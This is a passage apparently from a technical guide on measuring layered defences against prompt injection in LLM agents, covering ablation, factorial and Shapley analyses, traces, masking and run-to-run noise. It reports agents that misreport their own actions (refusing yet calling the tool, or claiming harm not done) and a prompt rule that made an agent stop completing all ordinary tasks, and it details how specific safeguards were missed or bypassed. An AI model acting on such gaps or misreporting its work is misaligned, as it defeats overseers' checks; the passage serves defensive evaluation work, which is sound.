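
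The output filter alone and the full stack each allowed no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Each of the other five safeguards, tested alone, allowed a leak with a severity score of at least 0.9 out of 1 within 3,000 attacks. When those five were tested together without the output filter, they allowed the 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks reported earlier, but the highest severity was 0.10.

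The paper concludes that stacking the other safeguards limits the severity of leaks but doesn't prevent them. Each secret in a response adds 0.30 to the score, so none of the 23 leaks contained a secret that the scorer could recognise, only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. The filter has a leave-one-out effect of 23 attacks in 5,000 if the attacker's goal is to obtain any text from the system prompt, but its measured effect is zero if the goal is to obtain a secret, because the other five safeguards also prevented that in this run.

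The filter's perfect record is less surprising given that both the filter and the scorer search for text copied from the system prompt, so the filter blocks nearly everything the scorer could count. Neither would detect a leak that reworded the instructions. The attacker also revised its prompts in response to each configuration, so the stacks with and without the filter faced different attacks. Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, co-wrote the paper and recommends its own tools in it. The experiment still gives a good reason to use an output filter for known secrets, but it doesn't show that the other safeguards are unnecessary.

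### Adding safeguards in sequence

In a cumulative design, the experimenter starts with an unprotected agent and adds one safeguard at a time. Each safeguard gets credit for the additional attacks it stops. The credit depends on the order because a later safeguard can only stop attacks that the earlier ones missed. For the email agent, the order F, J, L gives credits of 70, 10 and 15, while the order L, J, F gives 25, 60 and 10. J gets 70 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after F and L.

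*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) tested safeguards cumulatively on seven older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The agents answer questions using retrieved documents, some of which contain planted instructions. The attack success rate was 73.2% without safeguards. Adding a content filter reduced it to 41.0%, then adding stricter system prompts reduced it to 23.4%, and finally adding a check on the model's responses reduced it to 8.7%.

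The content filter accounts for 32.2 percentage points of the fall and the response check for only 14.7. But of the attacks that still succeeded when each was added, the filter stopped 44% and the response check stopped 63%. The response check may be the better safeguard, and its contribution smaller because fewer attacks were left for it to stop. This can't be determined from the table, which has no results for the response check or the prompt changes without the filter. A cumulative design is more useful to a developer who already knows the order in which to install safeguards and wants to decide when to stop adding them.

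*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* reports 40, 25, 6 and 0 findings for four versions of a system, where a finding is a response in which the test program observed a vulnerability. The version with 6 findings has only budget controls, without the refusal filter from the version with 25, so the series isn't cumulative. The full stack, which had 0 findings, contains both, plus authentication for the list of tools and a step that removes credentials from text.

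| Type of vulnerability | No safeguards | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosed | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leaked | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The budget controls limit the length of responses, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. They are meant to prevent excessive use, listed in the table as unbounded consumption. They also removed all nine findings of disclosed information, but only because the test program sent requests so quickly that the rate limit cut it off before any information leaked. The rate limit removed the jailbreak and system-prompt findings too, so the refusal filter isn't the only control that removes them. In a separate test with 60 prompts,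 the experimenters spaced out the requests to stay below the limit, and the budget controls blocked none of them.

The study never combines the refusal filter and the budget controls without the other two additions, so it can't measure how they interact. The paper acknowledges this and suggests testing all combinations next. The study's targets are small programs with canned replies, so ten repetitions gave identical counts. The experiment shows how a safeguard can protect against something it wasn't designed to stop, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in real agents.

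### All combinations, and the interaction between two safeguards

A full factorial design runs all $2^k$ configurations, so it can estimate both main effects and interactions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a main effect as the average influence of one factor across the settings of the others, and an interaction as the difference between the joint effect of several factors and the sum of their individual effects.

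For safeguards $i$ and $j$, with the set $C$ already on, the pairwise interaction is

$$I_{ij}(C) = v(C\cup\{i,j\}) - v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C\cup\{j\}) + v(C)$$

With L on, the interaction between F and J is

$$95 - 95 - 85 + 25 = -60$$

The negative sign means that the pair adds less than the sum of what each safeguard would add alone. The 60 are attacks 11 to 70, which both safeguards stop. J and L have an interaction of −10 because both stop attacks 71 to 80. F and L have an interaction of zero because they stop none of the same attacks.

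An interaction can also be positive, for instance when the judge is a routed stage. The filter alone might stop 50 attacks, the judge alone none, and the two together 70. The interaction is then +20, because the stack needs both safeguards to stop the additional 20 attacks.

Strong safeguards inevitably have some negative interaction. F and J each stop 70 of the same 100 attacks, so there must be at least 40 that both stop. If they failed independently, there would be about 49. An interaction of −60 therefore doesn't by itself show how strongly their misses are correlated.

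*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* defines a single term for three factors as their combined result minus the sum of their individual effects. For F, J and L this gives $95-(70+70+25)=-70$, which is the sum of −60 for the overlap between F and J and −10 for the overlap between J and L. Treating the −70 as a separate three-way effect would count both overlaps twice.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports tests of every subset of three safeguards in chatbots that look up documents before answering. One safeguard examines the user's request, another tags retrieved documents as untrusted, and the third checks later for injections that the others missed. The attack success rate was 11.3% with all three and 22.4% with the best pair, so removing any one safeguard raised the rate by at least 11.1 percentage points. None was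 redundant for the whole set of attacks, although two of them may still have stopped some of the same attacks.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids choosing one order for adding the safeguards. It averages a safeguard's added protection over every possible order. The six orders for F, J and L give these results:

| Order of addition | Added by F | Added by J | Added by L |
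|---|---|---|---|
| F, J, L | 70 | 10 | 15 |
| F, L, J | 70 | 0 | 25 |
| J, F, L | 10 | 70 | 15 |
| J, L, F | 10 | 70 | 15 |
| L, F, J | 70 | 0 | 25 |
| L, J, F | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| Average | 40 | 35 | 20 |

W adds nothing in any order, so its value is zero and including it doesn't change the others. The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq S\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(k-|C|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

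The bracket is what safeguard $i$ adds to the set $C$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. The values always add up to $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$, which here is the 95 attacks that the full stack stops. In this example, you can also get the values by giving each stopped attack one point and dividing it equally among the safeguards that can stop it. F gets 10 points for the attacks only it stops and 30 for the 60 it shares with J, for a total of 40.

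Shapley values divide credit for the whole stack's effect among the safeguards, but they don't show which safeguards are safe to remove. J has a value of 35, although removing it lets no more attacks succeed. L has a value of 20, but removing it lets more attacks succeed than removing any other safeguard. A developer who kept the safeguards with the highest values might remove W and then L, which would raise the attack success rate from 5% to 20%, whereas removing W and J would leave it at 5%.

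Shapley values also change when the stack changes. Without safeguard J, safeguard F gets full credit for attacks 11 to 70, and its value rises from 40 to 70 although F itself is the same. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026), which values attacks as material for improving a model's safety, similarly separates ranking individual attacks from choosing the best group, because the choice of group depends on how its members combine. Shapley values are still useful for comparing contributions. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), for instance, applies them to an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules.

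### An agent tested with all 32 subsets of its components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) is a useful example of what a full factorial design can reveal. Liu tested every subset of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. These components are meant to improve performance, so they are not safeguards, and the experiment measured answer quality without any attacks.

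On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several pieces of information, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with tool use alone (an average of 0.233 over ten runs) than with all five components (0.177). Liu calls this interference between components. Planning had a Shapley value of −0.029, meaning that it lowered the score on average. A safeguard could also have a negative value if it made attacks more likely to succeed, as the guardrails in NRT-Bench did with one model.

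Liu also reports that a component's effect can reverse when others are present. In a single run of all the subsets, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten runs, however, that four-component combination averaged 0.170, so random variation may explain much of the reversal. The evidence that adding all five components can lower this model's score is stronger.

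A formula that gave each component a fixed effect predicted the scores of left-out configurations better than one that also included pairwise interactions. This is only weak evidence that interactions hardly matter, because the good fit mostly reflects the large effect of tool use. Tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in the 32 published scores. It includes the command for submitting an answer, so every configuration without it is at a disadvantage.

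Greedy addition, which repeatedly adds whichever component helps most and stops when none helps, would have found the best subset in Liu's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the results table, tool use alone has an accuracy of 0.22, adding reflection raises it to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning to those two raises it to 0.43. Liu writes instead that the method would stop at tool use alone, and gives this as one reason to test every subset. Greedy addition can still fail elsewhere, particularly when two components help only in combination.

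### Cut sets and risk achievement worth

Reliability engineers use minimal cut sets to work out which failures a system with backups can survive. A minimal cut set is a group of components that makes the system fail if all of them fail, but not if any one of them still works. For a stack of safeguards, each attack has its own minimal cut sets. In the email example, every attack that the stack stops has exactly one.

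| Attacks | Number | Minimal cut set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | F |
| 11 to 70 | 60 | F and J |
| 71 to 80 | 10 | J and L |
| 81 to 95 | 15 | L |
| 96 to 100 | 5 | Empty, since these attacks already succeed |

This table gives the effect of removing any combination of safeguards. An attack gets through if the removed safeguards include everything in its cut set. Removing J and L lets through attacks 71 to 95, in addition to the five that already succeed, for a total of 30. Unlike a Shapley value, the table shows which attacks each safeguard is a backup for.

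So and colleagues use a related measure for their written rules called margin, the smallest number of deletions that pushes the rate of harm above an acceptable limit. In fault-tree analysis, which traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures, this would be the order of the smallest cut set. The four rules about logins had a margin of 2, because the agent could lose either of the two strong rules but not both.

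The result depends on how the experimenters count harm. A third rule requires the agent to check the account after logging in. If the agent has used someone else's login, the audit counts even this check as misuse. If the check were not counted, the third rule would also be enough on its own, and the margin would rise to 3.

The margin also depends on the attack success rate the developer will accept. If the developer of the email agent accepts a rate of up to 20%, the stack has a margin of 2. Removing any one safeguard keeps the rate within that limit, but removing any two of F, J and L lets at least 30% of attacks through. If the limit is 10%, the margin is only 1, because removing F alone raises the rate to 15%.

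Testing the current stack for harm can't reveal its margin. In an experiment by So and colleagues, an automated process repeatedly proposed deleting one of the login rules. To be accepted, a deletion had to improve task success on a batch of tasks and pass an audit of 120 harm runs. In six repetitions, the process never ended with harm above the limit, but five of the six final sets had a margin of only 1. The audit had allowed the process to delete the backup rules because the remaining rules still worked.

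Risk achievement worth is a more compact measure. It divides the risk when a component has failed by the normal risk:

$$\text{RAW}_i = \frac{\text{ASR}(S\setminus\{i\})}{\text{ASR}(S)}$$

Reliability engineers usually calculate risk achievement worth from estimated failure probabilities. An ablation measures it directly by switching the safeguard off. The full email stack lets 5 attacks through. Without F the number rises to 15, without J it stays at 5, and without L it rises to 20. The risk achievement worths are therefore 3, 1 and 4. W also has a value of 1, so this measure, like the leave-one-out effect, fails to detect backups. Removing F and J together lets 75 attacks through, which gives the pair a value of 15.

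A ratio can also change even if the safeguard stays the same. If the developer stopped four of the five remaining attacks independently of L, the full stack would let through one attack. Removing L would then let through 16, so L's risk achievement worth would rise from 4 to 16, although L would still prevent the same 15 attacks. If the full stack lets nothing through, as in the output-filter experiment, where the count rose from 0 to 23, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. Reporting the counts with and without the safeguard avoids these problems.

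### When there are too many configurations

The number of configurations doubles with every additional safeguard. Ten safeguards have 1,024 configurations, and running 100 attacks five times on each would take 512,000 attempts. A fractional factorial design requires fewer attempts because it tests only a balanced selection of the configurations, but this makes some effects impossible to separate from each other.

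Suppose the experimenter can afford only four of the eight configurations of F, J and L, and runs each safeguard alone and all three together. Each safeguard is on in two runs and off in the other two. The estimated effect of L is the average number of attacks stopped with L on, minus the average with L off:

$$\frac{25+95}{2}-\frac{70+70}{2}=-10$$

L appears to make the system less safe in these four runs, although its average effect over all eight configurations is +20. F and J are either both on or both off in the two runs with L, while exactly one of them is on in the two runs without it. The effect of L is therefore mixed with the effect of the overlap between F and J, which statisticians call aliasing. Aliasing is a serious danger when testing safeguards, since designers often install several that cover the same attacks.

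Larger selections of configurations can separate the main effects and pairwise interactions from one another. For five safeguards, a suitable set of 16 of the 32 possible configurations is enough. For ten, a suitable set of 128 of the 1,024 is enough. These designs still assume that interactions among three or more safeguards are small.

Plackett-Burman designs need even fewer runs and can screen up to 11 factors in 12, but pairwise interactions can distort their estimates. Researchers often use them to select factors for a fuller experiment. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) includes a materials example in which the researchers first fixed three of six factors and then tested all eight combinations of the other three. The same procedure could shorten a long list of safeguards, but a small estimated effect isn't enough reason to discard a safeguard that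 might overlap with another.

Many of the configurations in a factorial design have most safeguards off, so they may be unlike any system the developer would deploy. *TCARD* (2026) develops nearly balanced designs that constrain how many factors are on in each run, and applies them to prompts for language models. A similar constraint could keep most safeguards on in each test.

A developer who mainly wants to know which safeguards they can remove may not need a factorial design. Testing the full stack, then removing each safeguard alone and each pair together, takes $1+k+k(k-1)/2$ configurations for $k$ safeguards, or 56 for ten. If removing more safeguards never stops an attack that would otherwise succeed, this finds every minimal cut set of one or two safeguards for the attacks tested. It would show that F and J back each other up, but not that three safeguards each stop the same attack,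 because removing any two would leave the third to stop it.

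## Recording where an attack stopped and what stopped it

The tables above show how many attacks each configuration stopped, but not how. To learn how, the experimenter needs a trace, a step-by-step record of each attempt. A good trace shows where an attack failed and often which safeguard stopped it. It can also reveal overlap between safeguards that would otherwise be hard to find without testing many configurations.

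### Reasons an attack can fail

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to forward a contract, and the email agent never forwards it. The allow-list may have blocked the address. The model may have read the instruction and either refused it or carried on with the user's task. The agent may never have opened the malicious email. Or a filter run by the company hosting the model may have blocked the request before the model saw it. The attack success rate is zero in every case, but only the first is evidence that one of the developer's safeguards works.

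*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how often an agent never reaches a planted malicious instruction. A GPT-4o-mini agent had 20 tasks that each took three tool calls. Rashidi attached the instruction to the first tool's result, then to the second's, and so on up to a fifth position.

| Position of planted text | Followed | Resisted | Never reached | Success among attempts that reached it |
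|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

The attack success rate falls from 60% to zero largely because the agent had usually finished the task before reaching the planted text. The last column also falls, but the numbers are too small to show whether the agent became more resistant. Rashidi used the number of tool calls to infer whether the agent had reached the text, which isn't fully reliable because in one task the agent called the tool with the planted text first instead of third.

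An injection that reaches the agent can fail even if the agent doesn't refuse it. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) sorts failed injections that reached the agent into three groups: the agent ignored the instruction, explicitly rejected it, or tried to carry it out and failed. Ignoring was the most common in the paper's tool-use tests. An ignored instruction is weaker evidence of a safety mechanism than a refusal, because the agent may have found the text irrelevant to its task.

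An agent may refuse a task for reasons other than the attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 attacks found on GitHub against five models. Claude Sonnet returned no answer in 16 runs and Claude Opus in 22. With the hidden instructions removed, they still returned no answer in 4 and 6 runs respectively, apparently because of something in the visible content. An experimenter can detect this only by running the same task without the attack. *INFUSE* (2026) describes another case, where the agent stops because it believes a fake business rule in the planted text, so the attack has succeeded if the attacker wanted to halt the work.

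Sometimes an attack fails because the agent has no means of carrying it out. In a small pilot reported in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), one configuration had no successful attacks in 108 runs. It gave the agent an average of only about 2.4 tools at a time, and the tool the attacker needed was usually not among them. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* found that a benchmark can report a 0% attack success rate when no request reached a model.

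*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced 90 attacks with each of five models, through a system of cooperating agents that had no safeguards of its own. The attackers had planted instructions in tool results and shared memory. With GPT-5, hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, no attack succeeded. Azure's filter stopped 54, and the other 36 reached the model but failed. No attack succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Llama-3.1-8B either, although these had no provider filter. With Qwen3-4B, six attacks succeeded.

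Four of the five systems therefore had the same score, but one of them would lose much of its protection if the developer moved it to a host without a filter. The "handled by the model" category includes every failed attack that no filter blocked, whether the model refused the instruction or ignored it.

### What a trace has to record

To separate these cases, the trace of each attempt needs four things:

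- *Exposure*: whether the planted text reached the model, and at which step.
- *Verdicts*: which safeguards ran, what input each one received and what it decided.
- *Enforced action*: what the system did with the agent's proposed action, and which rule decided it.
- *Change of state*: what actually happened to the mailbox, the files or the bank account.

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, recorded exposure by putting a unique random token in each planted instruction. Software then searched for the token at four stages: in a tool result, in a note that the first agent saved to shared memory, in what a second agent read from that memory, and in an outgoing tool call. The experiment had 764 runs on five models, including 256 controls without an attack. Every attacked run exposed the model to the token, so the differences between models arose after exposure.

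In one scenario, the first agent reads a malicious web page and writes a summary for the second.

| Model | Runs | Token in the saved summary | Token in an outgoing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All 19 tokens that got into a summary also ended up in an outgoing call, so any protection came from the summarising step. In the Claude runs, the token never reached the second agent, so the absence of failures there doesn't show whether that agent could resist an attack. The method could also miss an attack if a summary omitted the token but passed on the instruction in other words. Searching for the attacker's address and the requested action as well would be safer.

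When the trace records a safeguard's verdict, it must distinguish a safeguard that found nothing from one that never ran. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested a gate that compares an action's recipients with an approved list. The gate looked for fields with names such as "recipient", but the benchmark's email tool used "recipients", so the gate never checked an email. It also caused no false alarms that might have revealed the fault.

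Missing verdicts also make failures hard to explain. Wang tested three safeguards separately and together on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, and every attack in both scenarios still succeeded. Wang attributes this to the safeguards monitoring the wrong channel. This is plausible for a detector that examined outgoing queries, since the malicious text arrived in incoming results. It is less convincing for a filter on memory writes. Wang points out that in another scenario the malicious text was in memory before the session began, but in the summary scenario the agent wrote it there during the run, so the filter should have examined it. A record of the filter's input and verdict would show whether it misjudged the text or never received it.

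Refusals by a provider need particular care because they can look like technical faults. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find security flaws, recorded 86 refusals, across 66 runs, that appeared in the transcripts as "API Error". Searching for "refused" would have been unreliable because it also matches "connection refused". The software around the agent may also hide the cause altogether. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which the software reported a refusal as an empty response and then called the model again.

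The third and fourth parts of the trace are necessary because an agent's words don't reliably show what it did. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that in 5% to 28% of the attacks scored as successful on Agent Security Bench, a widely used set of attacks on agents, the agent refused the harmful action but called the tool anyway. An agent can also claim to have taken a harmful action when it didn't. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that establishing a leak requires evidence that private information reached someone unauthorised, and that an agent's claim to have disclosed it isn't enough.

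An attack can also make partial progress without succeeding. In *ANGLER* (2026), web agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of attempts but reached the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. An agent can also complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In some of Wang's runs, the agent emailed a report to the right supervisor and then sent the token to the attacker, so a test that checked only whether the report arrived would have passed these runs.

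Checking only the final state can miss attacks. Yin found 11 attacks in the record of tool calls that a benchmark's official state checks had missed. Yin also lost the detailed traces of one stack to a logging fault, so the total of 123 blocked actions can't be divided into attacks and legitimate payments.

### Two stacks with the same attack success rate

Yin's main experiment compares two stacks of safeguards. The first has a keyword filter and a system-prompt rule against following outside instructions. The second has a confirmation gate and a parameter check. The gate allows risky actions only if the platform has recorded the user's approval. The model can't write to that record, so a planted claim that the user has approved doesn't satisfy the gate. The parameter check limits an action's parameters, such as which recipients it may name.

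Yin tested each configuration with 360 attacks and 20 ordinary tasks, using DeepSeek-chat as the agent's model. Yin counted an attack as successful only if it changed something, such as a ledger balance, and separately counted how often the agent proposed the harmful action.

| Safeguards on | Harmful action proposed | Attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 100% |
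| Prompt rule | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 49.2% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Prompt rule and keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Confirmation gate | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Parameter check | 49.4% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Confirmation gate and parameter check | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |

Both stacks of safeguards have an attack success rate of zero. With the gate and the parameter check, the agent proposed harmful actions as often as it did without safeguards, and the gate blocked them all. With the prompt rule and the filter, the agent proposed harmful actions about half as often and usually left the parameters empty, so there was nothing to execute, but it also stopped completing ordinary tasks.

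Yin calls the prompt-based stack's result of zero successful attacks "luck" because it depends on how one model reacts to one prompt. The trace shows that the model's behaviour stopped the attacks, but not how easily that behaviour would change. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, an outside benchmark, 11 of 576 attacks succeeded against the prompt rule and 3 of 576 against the gate-based stack, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The three that succeeded against the gate-based stack were all password changes, which have no recipient for the gate to check. On AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, the gate-based stack did no measurably better than having no safeguards.

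Counting blocked actions can overstate how much harm a safeguard prevented. The gate refused harmful proposals in 49.7% of attacks, but only 33.3% of attacks succeeded without any safeguards, so about a third of the refused proposals would probably have caused no harm anyway.

The gate alone stops every attack in Yin's experiment, so removing the parameter check changes nothing while the gate is in place. Yin writes that the two aren't redundant, because the gate controls whether an action happens and the parameter check controls what it may touch. To show that the check adds protection, the experiment would need attacks that misuse an action the user has really approved, since the gate would let those through.

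### How the first block hides the others

When safeguards run in sequence, the first one to block an attack usually ends the attempt. Later safeguards then don't run, so the trace doesn't show whether they would have stopped the attack too. This is called masking, and it is built into some evaluations. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, a run ends as soon as a detector raises an alarm or a guard blocks an action.

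Suppose the email agent's safeguards run in the order F, J, L. The trace then shows each safeguard blocking the same number of attacks as when the safeguards were added in that order, and these numbers again depend on the order. The trace shows J blocking 10 attacks, although removing J lets no attacks through.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment shows masking in a working system. ChannelGuard, the safeguard they built, compares text with a list of known attack phrases at six points where it passes between users, tools, memory and agents. When they added these gates, the same 90 attacks stopped in different places:

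| Model | Gates on | Stopped by gates | Stopped by provider | Handled by model | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 0 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 32 | 22 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 36 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0 | 0 | 84 | 6 |
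| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Llama, the gates blocked all 90 attacks, but the model resisted every one without them, so they prevented none. On Qwen, they also blocked 90, six of which would have succeeded without them. Hossain and colleagues argue that the gates are still worth having because the developer controls them and can keep them when the model changes. That is a reasonable argument for having a backup, but the number of blocks doesn't show how much protection the gates add today.

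The same researchers also removed the gates one at a time while attackers typed malicious instructions directly into the system. On Qwen, the full set of gates blocked 26 of 30 attacks and let one succeed. Without the gate on user input, 22 succeeded, so most of the attacks that gate blocked would otherwise have succeeded. On GPT-5, the full set blocked 17 of 30, and removing the input gate only raised the number of successful attacks from two to four. That rise may be random variation, since five attacks succeeded in another run with all the gates on.

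Several rules can also deny the same request at once. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a gate that checks requests against the permissions granted by the host system and then against a narrower "ticket". Its designers recomputed the reason for each of 1,473 refused requests and found that 798 were outside the host's permissions and 675 broke a ticket rule. If several ticket rules denied a request, a preset procedure picked one as the main reason. This makes the attribution repeatable, but an experimenter looking for overlap should keep the full list of rules that would have denied each request.

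### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, every safeguard gives a verdict but none of them acts on it. The attack continues to the end, so later safeguards get to examine it too. The experimenter has to use simulated tools, since attacks that the stack would normally stop will now succeed. For the email agent, enforced and shadow runs produce these records:

| Attacks | Blocked in an enforced run (order F, J, L) | "Block" verdicts in a shadow run |
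|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | F | F |
| 11 to 70 | F | F and J |
| 71 to 80 | J | J and L |
| 81 to 95 | L | L |
| 96 to 100 | None | None |

The last column reproduces the minimal cut sets using 100 attempts, whereas running all eight configurations of F, J and L would take 800. This works because each safeguard in the example checks the same attack regardless of what the others do.

Shadow verdicts can be wrong when one safeguard changes what the next one receives. ChannelGuard's gates, for example, shorten moderately suspicious text to its first two sentences. If the gates only record verdicts, later stages receive the whole text instead of the shortened version they would get in normal operation.

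This could mislead if, for example, the email filter F deletes suspicious sentences instead of blocking the message. In a shadow run, F deletes nothing and J flags attacks 11 to 70 in their original wording, so J looks like a complete backup for F. In an enforced run, F deletes the wording that J would have flagged, but in 20 of these attacks enough of the instruction survives for the agent to follow it. J passes all 20, so the two safeguards together let through attacks that J alone would have stopped, even though both gave a "block" verdict in the shadow run.

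Blocking can also change the agent's next step. In Yin's AgentDojo runs, the gate returned a message to the agent that its call had failed, and an agent that receives such a message may try to do the same thing another way. In a shadow run the call succeeds, so there is no second attempt for the safeguards to examine. Rules that react to past blocks, such as BARBICAN's tightening thresholds, would never take effect in a shadow run.

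When stages are routed, a judge that examines every message in the shadow run will give verdicts on some messages that the filter would never have forwarded. A "benign" verdict may also be unable to release a message, so the trace should record whether each input was in the admissible set. System-prompt rules can't be included in a shadow run because they change the model's behaviour and give no separate verdict. The experimenter has to leave them either on or off throughout.

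A simpler alternative is to collect a fixed set of attacks and give each one to every safeguard separately. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) did this with 33 attack variants that succeed without safeguards. A list of permitted tools would let through 27, a basic monitor 18, a hardened version of that monitor 6 and the strictest monitor 1. Testing safeguards separately avoids masking, but it again assumes that they would receive the same inputs in the full stack.

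An experimenter can test that assumption with a few enforced runs. The shadow record for the email agent predicts that 75 attacks will succeed with F and J both off. If an enforced run with those settings gives a clearly different number, the safeguards are affecting each other or the agent is reacting to blocks, and the shadow run can't replace the ablation.

### Alerts without effect

Some safeguards raise alerts but don't block anything themselves. An alert has no effect on an attack if the trace shows any of the following:

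- The alert fired and the harmful action ran anyway.
- The alert came after the harm.
- Another safeguard had already blocked the action.

Banner W in the email example raises an alert on 90 attacks. Suppose these are attacks 11 to 100, and the banner appears after the other safeguards have run but just before the agent acts. With the full stack on, 85 of the alerts are for attacks that F, J or L has already blocked. The other five appear while the agent carries out attacks 96 to 100, because it doesn't wait for the user to respond. If the developer moved the banner to the end of the session, those five alerts would come after the harm. Counting alerts would make W look like the best safeguard, with 90 detections against 70 each for F and J, even though it stops none of the attacks.

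An accurate alert can still come too late. *AgentSpy* (2026) tests a tool for monitoring agents, using skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a task) that contain a hidden malicious script. The agent carried out the malicious behaviour in 18 of 25 attacked runs. The tool raised alerts in 14 of those 18 and in none of the other 32 runs, 25 of which had no attack. Detection was good, but the alerts did not prevent the behaviour in any of the 14 runs. They could still help someone limit the damage, and measuring that benefit requires recording how quickly people respond and what they recover.

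Wang measured how far each of an agent's steps drifted from the wording of its task. In one scenario, drift was almost the same in attacked and clean runs for the first two steps. In the attacked runs, it rose sharply only at the third step, when the agent sent data to the attacker. An alarm based on drift would fire as the data left. A developer could calculate drift before allowing the call, but the signal may not be reliable enough for that. Wang's classifier, which relied heavily on drift, did no better than chance on types of attack it hadn't seen in training.

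A trace can also make an alert look useless when it has an indirect effect. In SafeHarness, for example, the trace might show that a later layer blocked the action, but the earlier pattern match may have triggered the closer check that caught it. To rule this out, the experimenter has to repeat the attacks with the alert switched off. The 16 configurations of the email agent already include these runs for W, and switching it off changes no outcome.

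## Repetition, noise and safe test conditions

Most models generate text partly at random, so the same attack on the same stack can fail in one run and succeed in the next. The email example leaves this out by assuming that a repeated attack always ends the same way. In a real test, if 5 attacks succeed with the filter on and 13 with it off, some or all of the difference may be due to chance.

### How much outcomes vary between runs

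Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured this variation on AgentDojo. They replayed each run exactly up to the step where the agent reads the planted instruction, then let the agent continue from there several times. Suppose attack $a$ succeeds with probability $p_a$, and the average over all attacks is $\bar p$. The variation in outcomes then has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}_a[p_a] + \mathbb{E}_a[p_a(1-p_a)]$$

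The first part comes from some attacks being stronger than others, and the second from the same attack ending differently from one run to the next. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the first part made up 91% of the total when the model acted without written reasoning, but only 62% when it reasoned first. An experimenter can keep the first part out of a comparison by running the same attacks in both configurations, and can reduce the second by running each attack several times.

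Repeating runs matters most for models that reason. For most of the models tested without reasoning, two runs of the same task had the same outcome 90% to 99% of the time. With reasoning, two runs agreed 65% to 94% of the time. On three of the four sets of tasks, Qwen3-8B with reasoning needed 3 to 11 runs per task before the majority result had a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome.

The overall attack success rate varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between runs, which is still enough to hide a small effect. On the travel tasks, for example, reasoning lowered the rate by 4.6 points, but Jia and colleagues calculated that running each task once with reasoning and once without would show the effect in the wrong direction 14% of the time.

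### Paired runs and the exact McNemar test

Suppose the experimenter runs 100 attacks on the email agent with the filter on, then the same 100 with it off:

| | Succeeds with filter off | Fails with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with filter on | 2 | 3 |
| Fails with filter on | 11 | 84 |

In 100 attacks, each run once with the filter on and once with it off, the success rate was 5% with the filter and 13% without it. Eleven attacks succeeded only without the filter, and 3 succeeded only with it. The other 86 ended the same way both times, so they don't help determine which configuration is safer.

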